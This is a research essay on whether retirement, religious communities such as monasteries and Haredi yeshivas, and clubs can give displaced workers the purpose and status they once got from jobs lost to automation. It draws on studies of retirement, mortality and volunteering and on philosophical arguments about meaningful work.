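People can stay satisfied with their lives and still feel less purpose. A 2002 meta-analysis by Martin Pinquart, covering 2,858 people, found that retirees had less purpose than people still working, though Chan and colleagues describe such differences as small. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found less purpose only among the fully retired. Partly retired people had about as much as those still working, which suggests that a little work may be enough to maintain a sense of purpose.

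These comparisons can mislead, because people may retire when their sense of purpose is already fading, or because of an illness or bereavement that also reduces it. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* addresses this problem by using the ages at which Americans can first claim a public pension. Reaching 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points. People don't suddenly become more likely to fall ill or be widowed at 62, so a jump in purpose at that age, beyond the normal effect of ageing, probably comes from retirement.

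Suppose that people's average sense of purpose jumped by 0.05 standard deviations at age 62. If only 17 in every 100 people retired because they reached that age, and only they were affected, their average gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

The researchers applied this method to 8,113 people, using both the early pension age and the normal one, and compared the result with simpler methods:

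| Method | Difference in purpose on retiring (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing retired people with workers | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Comparing each person before and after | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Using pension ages | +0.32 | +0.07 to +0.57 |

The gain of 0.32, or about 0.3 points on the study's six-point scale, is modest, and the range around it is wide. The gain was clearest in the first four years after retirement. Between four and eight years, the estimate was 0.20, and the true gain could have been zero.

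The result also applies only to people who retired because a pension became available. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a degree. Many were probably glad to leave. The study shows that leaving a poor job with a pension can increase purpose, but because it excluded anyone who reported being unemployed or disabled at any point, it doesn't show what happens to people who lose a job and can't find another.

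Retirement also has a drawback that surveys of satisfaction and purpose do not measure. Several studies that Chan and colleagues review found that it causes some decline in memory and other mental abilities. One of these studies used differences between countries' retirement policies to estimate the effect.

### Chosen and forced exits

Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working. Marabini, Henkens and van Solinge (2025) put the figure at one in four employees and study three causes: poor health, pressure from employers and mandatory retirement rules. Chan and colleagues report that, across countries, people who chose to retire have better mental and physical health than those who were forced to, even when researchers account for income, earlier health and the kind of job they left.

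*The Impact of Voluntary and Involuntary Retirement on Mental Health* (2016) compared the same Irish adults' answers to a 20-question depression scale in two survey rounds. It treated people who retired because of their own ill health separately, since illness can itself cause depression. Being forced to retire still harmed mental health, but the effect seemed to fade with time. That would help explain why Wang found nobody in lasting decline even though a quarter of retirees can feel forced out. Many of those retirees may be among the people who declined and then recovered.

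Part of the difference may come from how people remember leaving work. Someone who is miserable in retirement may be more inclined to say they were forced to retire, and someone who enjoys it may come to see a layoff as good luck.

*Achieving Well-being in Retirement* (Wang and Hesketh, 2012) summarises twenty years of research on what else makes the transition harder or easier. People tend to fare worse if they identified strongly with their work, retired earlier than they had planned or were unemployed just beforehand. They tend to fare better if they planned for retirement or have something else they want to do. Married retirees usually fare better than single ones, but not while their spouse is still working. The summary gives the direction of each influence but not its size, so we can't tell from it whether a strong work-based identity matters more than, say, a working spouse.

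People who received a redundancy payout or other financial incentive to retire also fared better. The money probably helped, but having a choice may have helped too, since many of them could presumably have refused the offer. An employer that automates a department might do less harm by paying volunteers to leave than by choosing whom to dismiss, even if the same number of jobs disappeared.

### When unemployed people reach retirement age

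If unemployed people suffer mainly because their days are empty, retiring should do little for them, because their days stay much the same and only the word for their situation changes. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) tests this with the German panel that Winkelmann and others used to study job loss. It compares 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from a job. The table shows averages for the last interview before retirement and the first one after it.

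| | Retiring from a job: before | After | Retiring from unemployment: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.17 | 7.16 | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Satisfaction with health (0–10) | 6.01 | 6.15 | 5.27 | 5.46 |
| Household income, adjusted for size (2006 euros) | 1,944 | 1,880 | 1,208 | 1,283 |

Retiring did not change the average satisfaction of people who had jobs, but unemployed people gained 0.35 points. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), that is about twice the gain newlyweds get. The improvement lasted for the five years that Hetschko and colleagues tracked. Better health and the slightly higher income do not seem to explain it, because unemployed men still gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from jobs.

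Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people's well-being depends partly on whether they live up to what others expect of someone in their position. Society expects people of working age to have a job but does not expect it of retired people. If I stands for the well-being that comes from meeting expectations, then

I(working age, employed) = I(retired, no job) > I(working age, no job).

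Employment and retirement rank equally, and unemployment ranks below both. A worker who retires therefore loses nothing, while an unemployed person who retires moves up without doing anything differently.

Other research supports this. Chan and colleagues cite a European study in which depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, although neither their benefits nor their social activities increased significantly. Wachtel, writing for the University of Southern California, reports that unemployed men of 50 were more than twice as likely to have symptoms of depression as those who had lost a spouse. By 65, the gap in mental health between employed and unemployed men had disappeared.

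Hetschko and colleagues go further and hold the norm to work "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. They argue that time structure and social contact can't matter much in the long run, since life satisfaction recovers fully when unemployed people retire, while both stay as they were. The evidence doesn't quite support this conclusion, which would seriously undermine Jahoda's theory, because they assumed that daily routines stay the same and did not measure them. The recovery could also have other causes, since a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit and retirement ends any worry about finding work. People who had been looking for a job just before they retired seemed to gain more than others, although the evidence for this is weak.

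Women who had been unemployed earlier in life gained 0.36 points on retiring, but women with no earlier unemployment gained almost nothing. Hetschko and colleagues see the larger gain among men as support for their theory, because men face more pressure to have a job.

Many of these people had no choice about when to retire, because German rules required people on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they qualified. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that the gain was even larger among people whose retirement was outside their control. Forced retirement hurts people who lose a job they wanted to keep, but it can help people who have already lost one, because it gives them a status that others accept.

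The study therefore suggests that much of what unemployed people lack is permission not to work. A congregation can treat its jobless members as full equals, but the retired Germans got their permission from the whole society, including employers, officials and neighbours. They also stopped hoping for a job. Hetschko and colleagues remark that "it is hope that keeps them unhappy while unemployed", so efforts to keep displaced workers motivated to search may also keep them unhappy.

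### Groups that people keep or lose

Retirement gives people the time to join clubs and congregations, but it can also cost them memberships that depended on work. Steffens, Cruwys and colleagues (2016), in *Social group memberships in retirement are associated with reduced risk*, studied 424 people in England who retired and 424 similar people who did not. The survey asked about eight kinds of group, including social clubs and religious groups. For retirees who had belonged to two groups, the risk of dying within six years was:

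- 2% if they stayed in both groups
- 5% if they left one
- 12% if they left both

Each group that a retiree left in the first year of retirement was also associated with a quality of life about 10% lower six years later. Exercise showed a similar pattern. According to Live Science's *Social Group Activities May Help Retirees Live Longer*, the risk of death was 3% for people who kept up vigorous weekly exercise and 11% for those who stopped.

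These large differences are based on only 28 deaths. Few of the retirees who died can have belonged to exactly two groups before retiring, so the percentages almost certainly come from a statistical model fitted to everyone rather than from counting deaths in each category. Self-rated health at the start did not predict who died, which is surprising for people in their fifties and sixties and suggests that the sample was too small to detect even fairly strong influences.

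Illness is the main alternative explanation, since people who are becoming frail often leave groups such as choirs before they die. Steffens and colleagues reply that they found no such pattern among people who had not retired, whom they had matched for health at the start. If illness explained everything, the pattern should have appeared there too. The argument is reasonable, but people who become seriously ill usually stop working, so the comparison group would contain fewer of them. Mo Wang, who was not involved in the study, told Reuters Health that retirees are hard to compare with people who did not go through retirement, and that healthier people tend to join more groups. Wang still thought that membership probably helps.

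A nationwide Japanese study, *Impact of the Changes in the Frequency of Social Participation*, also linked social activity to lower mortality among men. These men belonged to a generation with guaranteed lifetime employment and a strong commitment to their companies, so groups may help even people whose identity depended heavily on work. The same doubts about health apply to this study.

Neither study shows whether belonging to a church benefits retirees more than belonging to a bowling club. In Singapore, Chia and colleagues found that religious activity predicted well-being to a similar degree whether retirees were becoming more or less satisfied, which looks more like a general benefit than a buffer against declining satisfaction. What members do for each other may also matter. *Multiple Social Identities Enhance Health Post-Retirement* attributes the health benefits of belonging to several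 groups to the chances they offer to give support, which is close to what Jahoda meant by collective purpose.

### An hour or two of volunteering

Older volunteers report higher life satisfaction and more purpose than other people their age, and they tend to have better physical and mental health. Chan and colleagues note that these differences appear at about one hour of volunteering a week and grow little beyond two hours. The differences are larger when people do several kinds of voluntary work and feel appreciated. The Taiwanese researchers also found that volunteering mattered for well-being after retirement.

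Two hours a week is a twentieth of a full-time job, so volunteering can't replace the way a job structures time. It may help by giving people an answer when someone asks what they do, and one regular commitment might be enough for that. This would fit the German finding that a change of status can help even when daily life stays the same.

But selection would produce the same pattern, because anyone who volunteers is well enough to leave the house and probably has friends who asked them to help. If this explained the whole difference, people who volunteer one hour a week would look healthier than non-volunteers, but people who volunteer ten hours would look no healthier than those who volunteer one. Only an experiment can show whether volunteering itself improves health. One such experiment is the trial of Experience Corps, an American programme that places older volunteers in schools.

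Retirement does not seem to turn many people into volunteers or churchgoers. Most Americans stay about as active across different parts of life as they were before they retired. Passing the early retirement age did not make unemployed Europeans more sociable. The evidence on attendance at religious services is thinner because none of these studies measured it separately before and after retirement. Still, the overall pattern resembles what Kunze and Suppa found after plant closures, when people had far more free time but volunteered about as much as before.

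### How much of this applies at 40?

The evidence from retirees is hopeful. Millions of people go without work for decades and remain satisfied, and those who leave poor jobs may even gain purpose. The unemployed Germans felt better when they retired, even though they had no fuller timetable, no new friends and not much more money. If much of the harm of being without a job comes from a shared expectation that people should work, a society can change that expectation, as industrial societies did when they came to accept that people in their sixties need not work. A government could offer displaced workers a secure income under a respectable name, and congregations and clubs could add the hour or two of useful activity that seems to go with well-being.

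This evidence may not apply to displaced workers, because people honour retirement when they think retirees have earned it. A 40-year-old has not worked long enough to earn it, and would have to wait until 65 for a status that the unemployed Germans reached at around 61. The study of purpose followed people for at most eight years after they retired and found a clear gain only in the first four. Retirees also have friends who are free during the working day, while most of a displaced worker's friends would be at work if automation displaced only some workers. A working spouse might not help either, since the advantage of married retirees disappeared while their partners still had jobs.

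Hetschko and colleagues' own data suggest that unemployment close to retirement is unusually mild. Comparing each man with himself at other times, they estimated that the last spell of unemployment before retirement lowered life satisfaction by 0.29 points, while other spells lowered it by 0.64. Men near the end of their careers could look ahead to retirement as a respectable way out of unemployment, which a man of 40 cannot do. Many over 58 could also draw benefits without having to accept job offers.

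The sceptical case is stronger for the next decade or two, because automation is likely to remove some people's jobs well before it changes the expectation that adults work. Until then, a displaced 40-year-old would be more like the unemployed Germans before retirement than after it. The closest match among retirees is probably the Australian group who left work young and involuntarily, had no partner, and started with low satisfaction that kept falling.

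Congregations and clubs could still help people in that position somewhat, because membership of a choir or parish does not depend on an employer. Most people seem to carry their existing habits into retirement rather than start new ones, so the best time to join may be while they still have work.

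## How do communities built around prayer or study live without careers?

Retirees can stop working with a clear conscience because society as a whole accepts it. Monks, nuns and full-time religious students depend less on that acceptance because their own communities respect how they spend their days. They show that adults can live for decades without a career. But others often pay for their food and housing, they follow demanding rules, and most of them joined as young adults or grew up in the community.

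### How monks spend the day

Christian monks have no careers, but they work. The Rule of Benedict, a sixth-century text that Benedictine and Cistercian monasteries still follow, calls idleness "the enemy of the soul" and sets hours for manual labour and sacred reading. In summer, monks were to work from early morning until about ten, read until noon, eat and rest, then work again until evening prayer. They also met for prayer seven times during the day and once at night.

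The Rule of Saint Benedict requires monks to work but discourages them from taking pride in it. Monks own nothing, so none of them gets richer by working harder, and a craftsman who becomes conceited about his skill has to give up the craft until he is humble again. Traditionally, monasteries fed themselves from their own land and sold what their craftsmen made. Many now also depend on schools, guesthouses and donations.

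Theravada Buddhist monks, found mainly in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, follow rules that forbid them to dig soil or store food overnight. Many therefore walk through the village each morning with a bowl and eat what people give them, finishing by noon. They spend much of the rest of the day chanting, studying, meditating and doing chores. Villagers believe that feeding monks brings them religious merit. Zen monasteries in East Asia are closer to Benedict's model and treat manual work as part of the practice.

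Sending a son to a monastery may benefit even a poor family. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, a study of 713 Tibetans, found that 4.2% of people in households with a celibate monk died within seven years, compared with 9.5% in other households. But only 54 people died in total, and families that could spare a son may have been better off to begin with.

Joining a Christian monastery takes years. Under Benedict's Rule, an applicant waits at the gate for several days, then spends a year as a novice and hears the whole Rule read three times before promising to stay. The monastery keeps his old clothes in case he leaves. Catholic law now requires at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows before anyone commits for life. Theravada monks can leave much more easily, by telling another person that they are giving up the training. In Thailand, many men ordain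 for only a few weeks or a single rainy season.

### What the Cloister Study found

The demographer Marc Luy began the Cloister Study in 1997 to find out why women live longer than men. Monks and nuns have similar food, housing and routines, and their communities keep excellent records. In *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (2003), Luy compared more than 11,000 Bavarian monks and nuns with the general population between 1890 and 1995. Petrík reports in *Why monks outlive other men* that monks live about five years longer than other men. Biology seems to account for only about one year of the difference in lifespan between the sexes.

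Nuns do not seem to benefit in the same way. When tuberculosis was a leading cause of death, they died at higher rates than other women because many of them nursed patients in hospitals. The Cloister Study's *Publikationen / Publications* includes a 2011 talk by Luy titled "Why monks live longer but nuns do not". The monks' extra years may therefore reflect their avoidance of what shortens other men's lives more than any benefit of prayer.

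Less educated monks gain the most in lifespan from monastic life. In *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024) studied 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. They compared padres, who had degrees and often led the monastery, with brothers, who worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Outside monasteries, men of higher social status typically live five to ten years longer than men of lower status. Survival did not differ statistically significantly between padres and brothers in any generation. A humble role need not shorten a man's life if he has the same food, housing and medical care as his superiors and his work is safe.

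The study cannot separate these influences from companionship, routine or faith. Monasteries also turn away applicants with serious illnesses, which may explain part of the monks' advantage over other men. Schmitz and colleagues left out 405 men who died or quit before the age of 30, so their results mainly describe men suited to monastic life.

Luy found that monks were about as likely as other men to die from external causes, which include accidents, poisoning and suicide. The Cloister Study is therefore poor evidence that monastic life prevents deaths of despair. Research on monks' and nuns' health in general is mostly favourable, but *Czech and Slovak Members of Religious Institutes* describes it as sparse and ambiguous.

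### Full-time study in Israel

Ultra-Orthodox, or Haredi, Jews in Israel are a much larger example, and unlike monks they have families to support. They number about 1.45 million, or 14% of the population. Many of the men study sacred texts full-time, first in a yeshiva and then, after they marry, in a kollel, which pays a stipend. By 2023 there were 169,366 such students, 83% more than ten years earlier (Cahaner and Malach, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, 2025).

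54% of Haredi men aged 25 to 66 have paid work, compared with 81% of Haredi women. Men's employment rose from about a third in 2002 to just over half by 2015, but has hardly changed since. In Haredi households with a single earner, the earner is almost always the woman.

| | Haredi Jews | Other Jewish Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| Gross household income a month, 2022 (shekels) | 14,816 | 24,466 |
| Net income per person a month (shekels) | 4,027 | 8,307 |
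| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33% | 14% |
| Households without secure access to food, 2024 | 25% | 19% |
| People who volunteer | 40% | 23% |
| Adults who donate to the community | 89% | 61% |

These averages include families in which both parents work, so families of full-time students are probably poorer. Yet food insecurity is less common than the poverty rate would suggest. Haredi families are thrifty, shop at cheap community outlets and can borrow from interest-free loan funds.

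About a quarter of Haredim are satisfied with their economic situation, roughly the same share as among other Jews, who have twice the income per person. People may judge their finances by those of their neighbours, and in a Haredi town most neighbours also live modestly. Israel's official Social Survey has repeatedly found that Haredim are more satisfied with their lives overall than other Jewish Israelis. But that result covers all Haredim, so it doesn't show whether men who study are more satisfied than men who work, or whether the wives of men who study are as satisfied as their husbands.

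The best breakdown of what students' families live on is old, with figures from 1995. Israeli families with a father in yeshiva then had 42% of the income of the average two-parent family (Berman 1999, *Subsidized Sacrifice*). They earned only 18% of their own income, nearly all from the wife's job. Another 39% came from institutions, almost entirely as study stipends, and 32% came from child allowances. The government funded most of the stipends and allowances.

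### Why would anyone join such a demanding group?

The economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed that strict rules help a group by keeping out people who would contribute little. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), he modelled a religion as a club whose members benefit from each other's participation. Singing is better and charity more reliable when everyone takes part. Some people are therefore tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefits without doing their share. A congregation can't easily measure devotion, but it can insist on visible sacrifices, such as unusual clothing or a restricted diet. These sacrifices are hardest for people who enjoy life outside the group, so they are the most likely to stay away.

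Suppose that 30% of the people who might join a large community would give it ten hours a week, while the rest, the free riders, would give nothing. Membership is worth one point for each hour that the average member gives, so if everyone joins, the average is three hours and membership is worth three points. Now suppose the community requires years of study before it accepts anyone, and that each year lowers the value of joining by one point for a committed person but by four points for a free rider, who would rather be earning money.

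| Rule | Committed member | Free rider who joins |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 3 | 3 |
| Three years of study | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Three years, with a subsidy worth 8 points | 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Five years, with the same subsidy | 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 | 10 + 8 − 20 = −2 |

Requiring three years of study keeps free riders out, and committed members end up better off even if the study has no value. In the third row, the government starts paying every member. Free riders now want to join, and as they do, the average contribution falls and the 15 points shrink. To keep them out, the community has to require five years. Committed members gain only six points from the eight-point subsidy because the extra study uses up the other two.

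Berman (1998) used this logic in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* to explain why Haredi men in Israel studied for so long. In the mid-1990s they left yeshiva at about 40 on average, while Haredi men abroad rarely stayed past 25. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men aged 25 or older studied full-time. Israeli students received stipends and could put off military service, so a few years of study no longer proved that a man was devout, since he might just be avoiding the army. But avoiding the draft can't be the whole explanation, because 46% of Haredi men aged 41 to 45 were still studying even though they were already exempt for life.

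Berman used the rise of Shas, a party representing Haredi Jews of Middle Eastern and North African origin, as a further test. Shas won large subsidies for its own schools and yeshivas after 1984. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the share of men studying full-time rose from 38.0% to 53.9% in the Shas community and from 46.8% to 54.4% among Haredim of European origin. The increase was 8.3 percentage points larger in the Shas community. The average number of children per woman also rose by two in the Shas community and by 0.7 among Haredim of European origin. The subsidies are a plausible cause, but the Shas community might have been catching up anyway.

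The economist Yoram Weiss objected to Berman's account, arguing that a community should know a man well by the time he is 40, so he has little left to prove. Berman replied that older students consider themselves untested until they leave the yeshiva. They will also soon need the community's help to buy apartments for their children when they marry.

Other researchers doubt that screening explains so much. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Raynold argues that the club model ignores believers' most obvious motive for following strict rules, which is that they expect God to reward them. If people chose strict groups mainly because they had little to lose outside, members of each group should have similar incomes, but American data show that incomes vary widely within strict groups. Screening is also imperfect. *Untangling expectations and sacrifices*, a study of 256 Haredi men, found that their voluntary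 sacrifices only partly matched the community's formal admission criteria, so some free riders got in while some devout men remained outside.

Strict groups seem to get more from their members. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) reports that in American surveys from the late 1980s, people in strict denominations gave 3.4% of their income to their churches, compared with 2.2% in more lenient ones. But it also shows that most churches, including strict ones such as the Mormons, welcome people who contribute little, in the hope that some will become committed later. Groups like the Amish and Hasidic Jews instead grow mainly by having children. A displaced worker would have a much better chance of joining a church that seeks converts, though closed communities offer a more complete alternative to a career.

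Widespread automation could weaken the screening that Berman describes. Years of study prove commitment because students give up wages, so study would prove much less if there were few wages to give up. Strict communities might keep their members more easily but struggle to tell who was devout, and they might respond with new and harsher demands.

### The dispute over who serves

Other Israelis fund the Haredi way of life through their taxes, and many feel that their military service supports it too. In the state's early years the government exempted about 400 students from the army so that they could rebuild a tradition of learning that the Holocaust had nearly destroyed. It removed the limit on exemptions in 1977. Haredim now make up 23.5% of Israelis eligible for service, and the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre, expects that share to reach 40% by 2050, according to All Israel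 News.

The war that began in October 2023 made the arrangement much harder to defend. Reservists have served several tours, and resentment of the exemption is widespread, according to The New Indian Express's *Israel opposition touts progress ousting Netanyahu after U-turn on ultra-Orthodox* (2026). In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting yeshiva students as a group, or for funding the studies of those who should have enlisted.

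In July 2026 parliament passed a law that froze arrests of Haredi draft evaders. Judges suspended it within a day (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*). In September a nine-judge Supreme Court panel unanimously struck it down, and eight of the judges found it unconstitutional (Baruch, 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*).

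The issue then dominated talks on forming a new government. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026) reported that by 3 December 2026 Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to replace Benjamin Netanyahu as prime minister, had reached a draft deal with a Haredi party, but the party's rabbis still had to approve it. They had already declined to approve two earlier frameworks.

Exemption rules also keep some men in yeshiva who would rather work, because a student who takes a job can lose his exemption. In a 2020 survey quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, between 20% and 33% of Haredi men aged 18 to 30 said they would leave yeshiva to find a job if the exemption age were lower.

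A similar dispute could arise in any society where automation removes only some jobs. Full-time students have high status among Haredim, but many of the people who support them do not share that respect. Taxpayers who still had jobs might also lack respect for displaced workers whom the government paid to pray, study or volunteer.

### What members give up

Haredi women do much of the work that allows men to study. Four in five have jobs, and they have 6.5 children on average. Israel National News' *Working haredim* reports that those who work earn 11% more an hour than Haredi men. Many, however, work short hours in poorly paid fields. People can keep a respected role without a career much more easily when someone else in the household has a job and looks after the children.

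Leaving becomes harder the longer people stay. In Berman's data from the early 1990s, an extra year of secular schooling raised a man's wages by 9.4%, while an extra year in yeshiva raised them by only 1.8%. A man who leaves at 35 may have a large family, few qualifications and no friends outside the community. Monks and nuns face a similar problem. Under Catholic law, people who leave a religious order have no claim to payment for the work they did there, although the order should treat them fairly.

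The same ties that make help reliable also make it risky to disagree. Haredim who break with customs of dress or language can face ostracism, which is especially serious for families that depend on community loans and matchmaking. Monks explicitly vow obedience. Members also depend on donors and politicians they do not control. Berman calculated that outside support for Haredi students would have to double every 15 to 17 years to keep pace with population growth.

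### Could a lighter commitment do the same?

Monasteries and yeshivas give their members reliable material support, a respected role and daily obligations, and they demand a lot of anyone who wants to join. A meditation group could most easily copy the daily obligations, for instance by meeting every morning and expecting members to take turns cooking or cleaning. It could also ask newcomers to attend regularly for a few months before joining, which would discourage free riders without trapping anyone. But it could not house and feed its members, so they would need a pension or a guaranteed income. Few outsiders would regard meditating as an occupation.

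Research on meditation has mostly measured its effects on mood. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (Goyal et al., 2014) pooled 47 trials with 3,515 participants. After eight weeks, mindfulness programmes had reduced anxiety by 0.38 standard deviations and depression by 0.30. These gains are worthwhile, but the review found no evidence that meditation worked better than exercise, drugs or other therapies, so joining a walking group might help an unemployed person just as much.

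Longer retreats may also increase people's sense of purpose. In the Shamatha Project, researchers randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators to a three-month retreat in Colorado or to a waiting list, and those on the retreat gained more purpose in life than those on the waiting list. But the participants already valued meditation, and three months is short compared with a working life.

Part of the benefit of a short retreat may come from getting away. In a 2016 trial led by Elissa Epel, women felt less stressed and depressed after six days at a California resort, whether they learned to meditate or just had a holiday. Ten months later, the new meditators had fewer depressive symptoms than the holidaymakers, so meditation may have helped too. But people without jobs don't need a break from work, and their weeks would be just as empty when they got home.

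Temporary ordination in Thailand is a more promising model. A man who spends a rainy season as a monk gets food, a timetable and public respect, and he can return to ordinary life without disgrace. It works because villagers already feed the monks and consider ordination honourable. A new retreat centre for displaced workers would have to find other funding and earn that respect itself.

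## Can a congregation or club replace the meaning people found in work?

Monks, yeshiva students and contented retirees show that people can live well without careers, but not that someone who loses a career can get back what it meant to them by joining a church or a choir. A new role can probably supply much of what the old one did, though less reliably for people who join in order to feel better, and for some it won't lessen the loss.

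### The replacement argument

Many writers who think life would stay meaningful without jobs rely on a short argument:

- Work gives people certain goods besides money.
- People can find the same goods outside paid work.
- So losing work need not make anyone's life less meaningful.

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods that people find in work: achieving excellence, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward, and sees nothing in that definition to stop people from finding these goods elsewhere. He argues that they seldom do so now because their jobs take up their time.

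Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that work is bad for people, that anything hastening its end is therefore welcome, and that automation can hasten it. His complaints include rigid hierarchies and workers' lack of control over their time. On this view, a club could be better than a job, because members can vote out the chair or leave.

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind suggests that work seems irreplaceable because people find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which at present is work. On his view, people who grew up in a society without jobs would find meaning in something else.

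Germans who lost their jobs volunteered about as much as before, which fits poorly with Danaher's claim about time. But shame and money worries may have kept them from volunteering more, and these might not exist in the future Danaher hopes for.

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people must learn to love demanding activities when they are young. It reports that more than half of American adults do something artistic but only 2% centre their lives on it, and that attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much people read forty years later. Those attitudes leave two thirds of the variation unexplained, so the finding does not prove that adults cannot change.

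### Versailles, the charity board and the West End

Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, agrees that people don't need work to live meaningful lives, but dislikes the kind of society that tends to form without it. Her first case is the aristocracy of 18th-century Europe. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles, had wealth, free time and the best theatre in Europe, but he spent much of his life in disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in the presence of dukes. Aristocrats owed their dignity to family and class, so they were always defending both.

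Her modern cases are closer to congregations and clubs. Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in a Midwestern American city in 1984, almost none of whom had a paid job. They sat on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, and mostly raised funds. About a third disliked the work but felt obliged to do it. One said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful".

The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. They had jobs but took little pride in them, and cared much more about the relatives and childhood friends they saw almost every evening. Gans found their social life warm but very conformist. For example, boys might bully another boy for doing too well at school.

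Collier concludes that when people's dignity depends on belonging to a group, they start policing who belongs and how members behave. A job lets people earn respect for their work from those outside their own circle.

Collier chose these cases to illustrate a danger, so they can't show how common it is. They are also weaker evidence against clubs than against living entirely among family and social equals. The West Enders had no unions, Rotary clubs or bowling leagues, and Irish Americans ran their parish. A club with open membership and elected officers resembles a workplace in the way that matters to her, since a treasurer earns respect by keeping accurate accounts. Congregations fall in between, because many welcome anyone but expect members to hold certain beliefs and live in certain ways.

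### Why a good new role may not make up for the old one

The philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) gives the most direct reply to the replacement argument in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* He accepts Susskind's point that work matters so much only because of how society is organised. But he argues that people who lose their jobs in the coming decades will have lived in that society, and many of their neighbours will still be working. Scripter is writing about this period of uneven displacement, not a distant future in which nobody has ever had a job.

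He argues that meaning is "embedded" in that it depends on a person's surroundings. In a society that treats a job as proof of worth, even an absorbing hobby cannot replace a job. He also calls meaning "thick" because people build it up over their lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for projects that give people a reason to go on living. Someone who has spent thirty years on such a project can't simply choose another.

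Scripter gives the example of truckers whose jobs disappear when self-driving trucks arrive. A man who loves life on the road would suddenly lose his job, and there would be no similar job to move to. Churches and football clubs would still exist, but he might lack the skills or the desire to find meaning in them.

The replacement argument therefore also assumes that the displaced worker can take up the new activity and that the good it brings cancels out the loss. Scripter thinks both assumptions often fail. He compares losing an occupation to grief, which helps explain why the second can fail. A widow may remarry and be happy, but she has still lost her first husband.

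He concedes that people can form new identities, sometimes suddenly, that some will adapt easily, and that many jobs were never meaningful. This leaves the modest claim that some people will lose something that nothing else makes up for, and we can't determine how many from a philosophical argument.

Retirement is a rough test of whether people can let go of a long-held role. Most retirees remain satisfied, which suggests that people often can if they leave the role honourably. Those who identified strongly with their work tend to fare worse, as Scripter would expect. Retiring did not change the life histories of the unemployed Germans who gained from it, so their gains support his point about surroundings more than his point about personal history.

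### A nurse becomes a parish visitor

Imagine a 50-year-old nurse who has worked on the same hospital ward for 28 years. Machines take over the monitoring, medication and lifting, and the hospital no longer needs her. She receives a guaranteed income, and her parish asks her to visit its sick and housebound members three mornings a week.

When a nurse becomes a parish visitor, contributing to society carries over best of the four goods that Gheaus and Herzog name, because she still helps sick people. She can use some of her skill, and may notice that an old man is short of breath before he mentions it, but she no longer decides what to do about it. She has lost her colleagues' company and mostly works alone, though she may get to know the parish better. The families she visits are grateful, but strangers who used to respect her as a nurse may not know what a parish visitor is. Danaher could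 add that she no longer has night shifts or a manager, and now has time to sit and talk.

Whether this makes up for her loss depends on what she valued in nursing. If she valued looking after people who are ill, she is continuing the same project. If she valued working in a team that knew what to do in an emergency, visiting may be worthwhile and still leave her missing the ward every day. Scripter's theory thus suggests that a parish should ask displaced people what they cared about in their work before offering them whatever job needs doing.

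Collier's worry applies to the nurse too. The hospital employed her regardless of her beliefs, but if she quarrels with the priest or loses her faith, she could lose her role at church, her standing and many of her friends at once.

### What religious traditions teach about work and rest

Martin Luther taught that God calls people to ordinary occupations as well as to the priesthood. He counted being a parent as a calling, so a calling did not have to be paid. The English Puritan William Perkins was stricter, insisting that every able person needed a particular calling in which to serve others, and he condemned monks, beggars and idle gentlemen. In everyday speech, "vocation" has since come to mean little more than a job, which makes it easy to forget that the doctrine allowed for unpaid service.

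Catholic teaching defines work broadly. In *Laborem Exercens*, his encyclical on labour, Pope John Paul II (1981) counts any manual or intellectual activity as work, "whatever its nature or circumstances", including the daily toil of women who look after homes and children. He holds that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it, not from what it produces, so work is "for man" and not man "for work". On this view, a faster machine would not make a nurse's visits less valuable. But he also teaches that people become "more a human being" through work, which implies that someone who only consumed would miss out on something important. He calls technology an ally that can become almost an enemy when it "supplants" workers and takes away their satisfaction and responsibility.

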